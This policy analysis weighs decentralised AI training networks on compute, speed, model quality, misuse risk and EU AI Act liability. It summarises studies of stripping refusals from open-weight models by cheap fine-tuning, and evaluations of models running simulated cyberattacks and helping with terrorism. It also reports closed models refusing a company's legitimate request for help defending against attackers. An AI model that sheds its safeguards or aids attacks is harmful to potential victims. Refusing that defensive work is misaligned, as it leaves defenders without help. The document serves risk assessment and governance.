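Frontier runs have probably grown since Grok 4. If they kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports, the largest runs of late 2026 would be near $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Estimates based on data-centre capacity are similar. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train about 70 models of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days. If GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, that is $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in total. At that rate, Fairwater could have done all of Covenant-72B's pre-training in about 45 minutes. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than double Fairwater's capacity by the end of 2026, and in November Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI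 data centre. On these figures, a frontier run could now be 6,000 to 10,000 times the size of Covenant-72B.

### How fast the networks work

A total does not show how long a network would need for something bigger. For that we need its speed, which Lidin and colleagues give enough detail to calculate. In each round of Covenant-72B, every peer took 30 steps, and each step covered 192 passages of 2,048 tokens:

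$$30 \times 192 \times 2{,}048 \approx 11.8 \text{ million tokens}.$$

An average of 16.9 peers had their work accepted, so a round covered about 199 million tokens. It lasted 20 minutes, plus 70 seconds for exchanging updates, or 1,270 seconds in all. The speed was therefore

$$\frac{6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (199 \times 10^{6})}{1{,}270 \text{ seconds}} \approx 7 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}.$$

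At that speed, $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 4.7 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the rounds ran without a break, in which case the whole run would have taken 81 days. The run began on 12 September 2025, and Epoch AI described it as still under way on 29 December, 108 days later. Including any breaks, the network therefore averaged at most $5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, and would need more than six years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP at that rate. Some of the lost time may be due to problems that Covenant AI reported early on, when the validator sometimes ran out of memory and peers fell out of sync.

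Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for the same network: $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, about 13 times the figure derived here. It calls this "effective throughput", but the number looks like what the chips could do on paper. In its article on AI's power problem, Epoch AI credits 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP per second, or $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ each. Covenant-72B had room for 20 peers with eight such chips apiece, and

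$$160 \times (5.4 \times 10^{15}) \approx 9 \times 10^{17}.$$

If that is where the number comes from, the peers achieved about 8 per cent of their rated speed. The figure is low partly because the rating appears to be for 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and partly because there were usually fewer than 20 peers. Allowing for both, the peers used nearly a fifth of what their chips could do, compared with 36 to 41 per cent in INTELLECT-1.

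The choice of figure changes how far behind the network seems. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre achieves $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second, assuming its chips reach only 30 per cent of their rated speed, and concludes that the network is about 300 times slower. Comparing achieved speeds for both puts the network about 4,400 times behind.

Pluralis-8B ran at an eighth of Covenant-72B's speed. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or $9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At that rate, it would have needed about 36 years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP.

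### What slow connections cost

Avraham and colleagues report that Agora was 63 per cent as efficient as a data centre. They divided the tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of all the chips, then did the same for a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B. Agora's steady result was 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated capacity. This is good for machines scattered across the internet, but it measures only how fully the chips were used, not how much the model learned from each token.

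Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's training loss (its average error in predicting text) with that of a reference run on a conventional cluster. The reference run did slightly better, but it covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison isolates the damage from unreliable machines and patchy averaging. It would not show any harm from the compression itself, which would affect both runs equally.

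### How good the models are

Covenant-72B's best-known result is its score of 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that used nearly twice as much computing, scored 65.6 per cent. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and an unfinished version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, no better than chance.

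Covenant-72B showed that unvetted strangers could train a model as good as a leading open-weight one from 2023. It is weaker evidence that decentralised training does not reduce quality, because Covenant AI had better training text than Meta had in 2023. About a quarter of the data in the final stage of pre-training was also instruction-and-answer examples, which may help on exams. Covenant-72B scored about four points below Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues attribute such differences to data and training recipes, and acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

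INTELLECT-1 did worse for its size. Jaghouar and colleagues raised its MMLU score to 37.5 by giving it five worked examples before each question. Meta's original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 46.9 on the same test, though its training used only 30 per cent more computing.

By late 2026 all these comparisons are out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic whose newsletter follows decentralised training closely, called Covenant-72B a model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024" (*ImportAI 449*, 2026). Its chat version scored 40.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The evaluation log *First-step Evaluation Report* lists scores of 79.4 for Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with one-eighteenth as many parameters, and 85.2 for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The tests were not identical, and the newer models work through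 a problem at length before answering, which Covenant AI did not train its model to do. But a gap of nearly 40 points is too large to blame on test conditions. Someone who wants a capable model today would do far better to download a small one than to use the largest that a permissionless network has trained.

The comparison also shows that total compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company, which is developing AI programmers, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic says it used about half as much compute as GPT-3 took in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so half its total is about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a third of what was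 used to train Covenant-72B.

On Covenant-72B's network, at $7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro Base would take 3.7 years to train with DeepSeek's methods and 27 days with Magic's. Magic compared the models on how well they predict text, including private computer code, which does not guarantee that they would perform equally well as assistants. Magic also trained in a data centre, and its methods might not work with heavy compression and infrequent synchronisation. If they did, a network the size of Covenant-72B's could pre-train a model close to the best open-weight ones. Assessments of a network should therefore consider its training recipe as well as its chips, and should not rely on a year-old compute estimate.

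### Will the networks catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI forecast how far decentralised training could grow. Since 2020 its largest runs had grown 600,000-fold, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. The gap between them was about a thousandfold. If both trends continued, the number of years needed to close a gap of $G$ would be

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (20/5)},$$

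which is five years for a gap of 1,000. Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half. It did not expect the trend to last that long, and concluded that the networks were unlikely to catch up this decade.

The main limit on the size of these training runs was the number of chips, and the connections could have carried larger runs. Epoch AI calculated that heavier compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the computing could grow by $8 \times 8 = 64$ times. Covenant-72B supports Epoch's conclusion about connections. It was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, but its peers exchanged updates in 70 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for INTELLECT-1. It learned from only 10 per cent more text, so its total computing rose eightfold, rather than the fiftyfold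 it would have risen if the text had grown in proportion to the model.

How many chips a network could gather is the most uncertain part of the forecast. Epoch AI considered three comparisons:

- **Folding@home** peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second. In 100 days that would give $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin** has attracted about $30 billion of mining equipment. The same money would pay for a data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.
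- **All the AI chips in the world** were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest single data centre held less than 2 per cent of them. Many of the rest may sit idle for long periods.

The Folding@home figure is a high estimate for training, because the network simulated proteins rather than training a model. In Pluralis-8B, the chips achieved 24 per cent of their rated speed. If Folding@home's machines achieved the same percentage, they would yield $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 100 days, before any loss from having so many participants.

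Mining equipment cannot train a model, so the Bitcoin comparison assumes that investors would put as much money into a training network as they put into mining. But the Bitcoin software fixes miners' payment in advance, whereas a training network has to find someone who values the model. An investor with $30 billion could also build a data centre, which would train more efficiently. Epoch AI makes this point about the frontier companies, but it applies to anyone with that much money. A network would be the better choice only for an investor with some other motive, such as preventing any one company from controlling the model.

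Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8, which suggests that this rate would end sooner. Runs would reach even the Bitcoin ceiling by late 2028, well before the five years they need to catch up have passed.

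The two permissionless runs of 2026 give mixed evidence on the supply of chips. Covenant-72B was short of participants, probably because few people have eight B200s to spare. But far more people asked to join Pluralis-8B than its limit of about 60 contributors allowed. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to the model's last stage, its bottleneck, because extra copies of that stage would have drifted apart and slowed the learning. So for consumer hardware, the software limited the run before the supply of volunteers did. But the volunteers had little computing power by frontier standards. If Pluralis had let in a machine from each of the 612 addresses that applied, all at the same time, and the system had sped up in proportion, it would have run at about $9 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, only slightly faster than Covenant-72B.

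Growth also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and finished 13 to 16 months later, a growth rate of five to seven times a year. Pluralis-8B, which came later, was smaller than either. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of around $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, and neither of that year's permissionless runs came close. Two or three runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could change the estimate. But if these runs grew sevenfold a year and frontier runs fivefold, closing a thousandfold gap would take about two decades, and if both grew fivefold, it would never close.

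Forecasts based on parameters have been more accurate, though they can be misleading. Import AI (2025), an earlier issue of Clark's newsletter, predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was under way by then. The same issue counted INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, as confirming a previous prediction of a 30-billion-parameter run, although INTELLECT-2's network did not pre-train the model.

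### Why post-training suits these networks better

INTELLECT-2's network did only post-training, meaning any training after pre-training. It gave QwQ-32B more reinforcement learning, which avoids most of the obstacles described so far because contributors return written answers and don't have to exchange updates to the weights.

Contributors also need less memory, because running a model takes less than training it. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

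The timings from INTELLECT-2 show how well the work suits slow connections. Each new version of the model, at 62 gigabytes, took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the contributors. In the main experiment, enough checked answers for the next update had arrived 29 minutes later. The central machines took about 21 minutes to make an update, and they spent little time waiting because they could work on one batch while contributors prepared another.

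The contributors' share of the computing, already about four-fifths, should rise as the problems get harder. If all attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, and the software discards the whole group. Harder problems produce more discarded attempts for each useful one, and contributors can generate those attempts separately. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this to make networks suitable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

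What the network added to QwQ-32B is less impressive:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| **AIME 2025** (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| **LiveCodeBench** (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| **GPQA Diamond** (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| **IFEval** (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Each AIME set has 30 questions, so the largest gain, 2.2 points, amounts to less than one question. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the fall on IFEval to training only on mathematics and programming. They also wanted the model to keep its reasoning to a length the user sets, but it did not learn to do this reliably in the two weeks of experiments.

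Other researchers doubt that there was any gain. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a range of reasoning models under uniform conditions and found that many reported improvements shrank or vanished against well-tuned baselines. Kryś and colleagues cite this work as evidence that INTELLECT-2 may even be worse than the model it started from. They add that the cause could be the decentralised set-up or general weaknesses in this kind of training.

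The second explanation has some support. QwQ-32B had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. Jaghouar and colleagues found it less stable to train than another model built on the same base model, and suspect the earlier training was the cause. They think a better starting model or better training problems would produce larger gains. Prime Intellect did not test this idea on a network with its next model, INTELLECT-3, which it trained in a centralised setting.

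INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that strangers can do most of the computing for post-training, but not yet that they can make a strong model much stronger. What a network could produce depends more on the starting model than on the network's own computing. INTELLECT-2 scored far above anything that a permissionless network has pre-trained, and nearly all of that lead came from its starting model, QwQ-32B. A network that can run the best available open-weight model starts with that model's abilities, including any that people could misuse after fine-tuning.

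## Judging how much misuse risk the network adds

Someone who means harm could use a training network in three ways: join a run that others have organised, start a separate run with the same kind of software, or fine-tune weights that a network has released. These routes differ in cost, in what they produce and in who might notice, so a single verdict on decentralised training as a whole makes little sense.

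### Three routes to misuse

A malicious person gains very little by joining a shared run. Covenant AI chose the text that Covenant-72B learned from, so a participant who did the assigned work had no say in what the model learned. (Corrupting the model with bad updates is sabotage, a separate problem.) Covenant-72B's peers got the full weights, but anyone else could get them too once Covenant AI published them. Pluralis-8B's contributors got only a slice of the model. In both runs the organiser could see what each ID or account was doing, though not necessarily who was using it.

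Early access to the weights would matter if the model turned out to be dangerous. The organisers of a run like Covenant-72B could decide not to publish such a model, but every peer would already have a copy.

Someone who starts a separate run can choose the training text, leave out safety training and keep the model secret. Nous Research and others publish their code, so the software is free, but the chips are expensive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million chip-hours at $1.80 each. Covenant-72B roughly matched the largest of those models, so several million dollars would have bought a model that was good by 2023 standards. Better methods, such as Magic's, would reduce the cost for someone who knew them.

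A permissionless network would also be of little use to someone with something to hide, because strangers who joined would see the training text and, in a DiLoCo run, could leave with the weights. Renting machines would be safer, and the companies renting them out would then be best placed to notice misuse. Kryś and colleagues warn that work on checking customers' identities and monitoring what they run is not keeping pace. Low-communication training also makes it easier to divide a run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own part, though Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

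A cheaper version of this route skips pre-training. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes post-training an existing open-weight model with 36 billion parameters entirely on the company's Psyche network, using 24 nodes. On a set of standard tests, the result beat a version that the company had trained conventionally. A malicious group could do the same with any base model. But the conventional version shows that a group with one suitable cluster would not need a network.

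Fine-tuning released weights costs far less. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, cites a case in which fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 per cent. Covenant-72B is almost the same size. Someone who fine-tunes a model this way gets one that rarely refuses harmful requests, and with more money and data can train it further in a harmful subject.

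Someone could probably strip the safeguards from an open-weight model without being noticed, because the work can happen on private hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot see who has the weights or what they do with them. They also note that most users never have to remove the safeguards themselves. One skilled team can do it and republish the model, and people with no technical ability can then download it.

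### The marginal risk test

Misuse can be cheap without being additional. A criminal who fine-tunes Covenant-72B might otherwise have fine-tuned something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it:

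1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When seven earlier studies of misuse were compared with this list, six were judged incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe.

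Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. But they considered the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a laptop or phone, and such images had already harmed people.

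The second example also shows how strongly the added risk depends on the baseline. Open image models added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop. Another image model of the same quality, released today, would add much less, because the earlier ones are still in circulation. Anyone assessing a training network therefore has to specify what it is being compared with.

### Comparing network-trained models with what people can download

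Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into a company's computers. It can rent servers but cannot afford to train a large model. Without a network-trained model, it would use the best open-weight model it could download and run.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures that alternative. In mid-2026 the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested for cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in total. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

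Within weeks, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody directs it and gives it access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

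Covenant-72B is much weaker than GLM-5.2. Even a small open-weight model far outscored Covenant-72B on a general exam. A group is very unlikely to get further with Covenant-72B than with GLM-5.2, which is not expensive to use. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The group might still prefer the weaker model if the stronger ones refused to help, but the stronger models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this delayed the testers only briefly. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

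Hardware is a better reason to doubt the comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Many people who download it can't run it. The same article cites scores on a general index of ability from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40, 23 points below. For a group with one server, the fair comparison is therefore with the best open model it can run, not Kimi K3.

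On present evidence, Covenant-72B adds almost nothing to this threat, and the same is true of the smaller Pluralis-8B. At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B needs 144 gigabytes of memory, far more than the small models that outperform it. A group with little hardware would do better with one of those smaller models, and a group with a lot could run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, such as a simplified evaluation. Z.ai releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in which models count as well below the frontier. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad, but think governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier and defences improve.

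### What malicious fine-tuning adds

A model's behaviour at release can understate the danger, because an attacker may train it further. OpenAI examined this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

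Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially on many tests. It beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on all the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, then one of the leading open-weight models.

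The cyberattack training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model tested, including o3, failed completely without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which specialised training did not fix.

OpenAI had already classed o3 as below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers judged the altered gpt-oss to be below "High" too, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

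The study probably overstated what gpt-oss added beyond rival open models, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. The cyberattack results are the most outdated. A year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes finish a long simulated attack without malicious fine-tuning, though in a different simulation.

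*Guardrails Under Test* covers a wider range of models in less depth. Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism, using single messages with no follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and about a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Two of the models were versions with their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

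This pilot compared the models' answers with a web search, so it comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a count of refusals would. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. But the pilot included only two models with their safeguards removed, too few to establish how such models behave in general. According to the article, removing safeguards can damage a model's performance, whereas Wallace and colleagues kept gpt-oss's abilities intact. The damage probably depends on the skill of whoever removes the safeguards.

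Both studies suggest that fine-tuning reduces a model's refusals much more reliably than it improves its abilities. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. A malicious group would therefore get more from fine-tuning a strong model than a weak one, which is another reason to pass over today's network-trained models.

### Models released with few refusals

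Some developers leave out most refusals on purpose. Among companies that train models on open networks, the clearest example is Nous Research, which created the Psyche network. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, 2024) describes a model that follows its instructions exactly and neutrally, unlike commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. The report states, "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." Nous Research advertised the next version, Hermes 4, as "unencumbered by censorship".

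Nous Research measures how often models refuse requests with its own test, RefusalBench, on which a higher score means fewer refusals. In the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Hermes 4 model scores 57.1, compared with 34.3 for a large Qwen3 model and 16.7 for DeepSeek R1. Nous Research says that Hermes 4.3, the version it post-trained on Psyche, set a new record on the test among popular open and closed models. It describes the model as helpful and aligned with the user's values.

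The argument for such models is partly about who should decide what is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues write that the developer of a closed model imposes one view on everyone, while people who have the weights can set different limits. Some research also depends on unfiltered output, such as social scientists' simulations of online behavior, including abuse.

Refusals can also obstruct defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, turned to leading closed models for help after attackers broke in. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used an open-weight GLM model instead.

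However, a developer who publishes such a model cannot give it to defenders without also giving it to attackers. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that how readily a model helps matters as much as its knowledge. It warns especially about people who are radicalising on their own. A chatbot might not give such a person a weapon design, but over a long conversation it could remove their doubts, correct their mistakes and encourage them.

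Hermes 4.3 saves a determined attacker little money or effort, since they could instead spend a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning or download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. It may have a greater effect on people who would never look for such a model but might use a well-known company's product. It also runs on ordinary graphics cards, so people can use it without going through an online service whose operator could notice them.

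Psyche had little to do with how rarely Nous Research's models refuse requests. Nous had already released Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which refuse few requests, before it post-trained a production model entirely on Psyche. Concerns about a network-trained model's refusals are better directed at whoever chose the post-training data, because spreading training across many machines does not make a model more compliant.

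### Documented misuse and what its absence can show

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that violent misuse of AI is a real threat, but not that permissionless networks contribute to it, since *Guardrails Under Test* does not link any of the cases to a model trained on such a network.

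In their 2025 account of the risks, Kryś and colleagues give no example of anyone misusing a network-trained model, or of a malicious customer renting chips from a market that doesn't check identities. Their concern about such customers is based on what the technology makes possible.

A lack of known cases would be reassuring only if somebody were likely to notice and report them. Suppose that investigators publicly trace one case in twenty to the model involved. If there had been ten cases, the chance that the public had heard of none would be

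$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The figure of one in twenty is invented, but the true one is probably low. Developers can't watch what happens to weights after release, and altered copies may circulate under other names. Prosecutions also come months or years after the events. A seller on a compute market that never asks who its customers are may have no records to give investigators.

CFG's *Beyond the binary* makes the same point about open-weight models in general, arguing that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because the absence is evidence that these models are not already causing frequent, conspicuous disasters. But it is very weak evidence about rare or hidden misuse, and almost no evidence about models more capable than those now available. For network-trained models, a simpler explanation is that criminals have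 better models to choose from.

### When the answer would change

The low estimate for today's networks depends on other developers continuing to give away stronger models. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter more if those developers stop. There are some signs that developers are becoming less open. @IT reports that Meta has moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, that Moonshot AI tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown. The reasons for delay have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial considerations.

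A government could also bring about the change. Beijing's policy matters a great deal because nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping called for both in the same speech in July 2026. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it, and that a major American laboratory had returned to releasing weights. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate that they trail closed ones by about four months is in line with Epoch AI's.

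Even if every leading developer stopped releasing open-weight models at once, people would keep the copies they already had, so the baseline would stop rising but not fall. A network would add risk once it produced a model better than the best one people had already downloaded. At Covenant-72B's speed, pre-training a model to match a leading open-weight one could take from about a month to several years, depending on the methods. Networks could pass the baseline sooner by post-training the models that people had already downloaded.

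A network could also add risk while open releases continue, by training a model that is weak in general but strong in one dangerous subject. Some developers now filter hazardous material out of their training text. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was too mild to show much effect. The model was trained on about half as much biology text as a comparable closed model and did about as well on biology tests. But Tse and colleagues cite studies in which the effects of stronger filtering held up well against later fine-tuning. If leading developers adopt stronger filtering, a network that trains on unfiltered text could produce a model with dangerous knowledge that better models lack. General exam scores would not reveal this, so an assessor should test the model on the dangerous subject itself.

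The marginal risk test has a weakness that grows with time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, even though the models together become very dangerous. Tse and colleagues raise this problem, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

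A permissionless network therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison of its model with others. Before training starts, the organisers could decide which abilities would be too dangerous to spread, even if other models already have them, and then test intermediate versions of the model for those abilities. If every peer receives the weights during training, a test at the end comes too late to keep the model from the participants.

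## Deciding who is legally responsible for the model

A limit on dangerous abilities means little unless somebody has a duty to keep to it. In a permissionless run, the candidates are:

- the protocol authors, who write the training software
- the company or foundation that launches the run
- the validators
- the people who contribute computing power
- the holders of the network's token, if it has one
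- whoever publishes the weights
- whoever later fine-tunes them

Laws written for AI put most of their duties on one party, which the EU calls the provider and some American states call the frontier developer. These duties typically include publishing documents and reporting incidents, and many apply before anyone is harmed. Compensation and criminal punishment mostly come under older, general law, which can hold several parties liable at once.

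### The provider under the EU's AI Act

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition includes providers of free models, and the provider can be based anywhere.

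The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to cases that resemble a training network. Someone who develops a model and uploads it to a public repository is its provider, and the repository's owner is not. If various people and organisations develop a model for a consortium or looser collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the group itself. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of this part of the Act on them.

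Most of the candidates are not providers individually. Protocol authors publish software, not a model. Validators and compute contributors help develop a model but don't offer it to anyone under their own names, and token holders may only finance it. The Act could still apply to them as members of a collaborative that is itself the provider, but the guidelines do not explain how its members would share the duties.

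### The two EU thresholds

Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Neither Pluralis-8B nor INTELLECT-1 meets this test. The test is only indicative, and a model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it cannot competently do a wide range of tasks. Consilience exceeds the compute threshold at $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but an unfinished version did no better than chance on a general exam, so Nous Research could have argued that this version was not general-purpose.

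Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The provider of a designated or presumed systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Dividing the training among strangers does not lower the model's total compute because, under the guidelines, it includes the compute used to produce every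 set of weights that developers average together.

Two of these rules would be awkward to apply to a permissionless run. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. This rule is based on the assumption that developers know early because they allocate their computing in advance. Nobody can know in advance who will join an open network, and Covenant AI could only estimate how many tokens its peers had processed. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent and expects providers near the threshold to keep checking.

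The security duty is harder to meet. The Commission counts the theft or escape of a model's weights as a serious incident, yet a DiLoCo run sends the full weights to every peer after each round. A provider probably could not protect a systemic-risk model while giving copies to unvetted participants. A network like Agora, which gives each contributor only a slice of the weights, would have a better case that it meets the duty.

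### What the open-source exemption covers

A provider that publishes a model openly no longer has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data, because the weights reveal little about the text the model was trained on.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires an extra fee from companies with many users, but it may include proportionate safety restrictions. The provider may not make money from access to the model, for instance by offering it only on a paid website, though it may sell optional support.

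A token that rewards trainers probably does not disqualify the model from the exemption, because it costs the model's users nothing. Requiring people to buy the token to use the model would disqualify it. In either case, a token with a market price makes it harder for the organisers to argue that the run was not a commercial activity.

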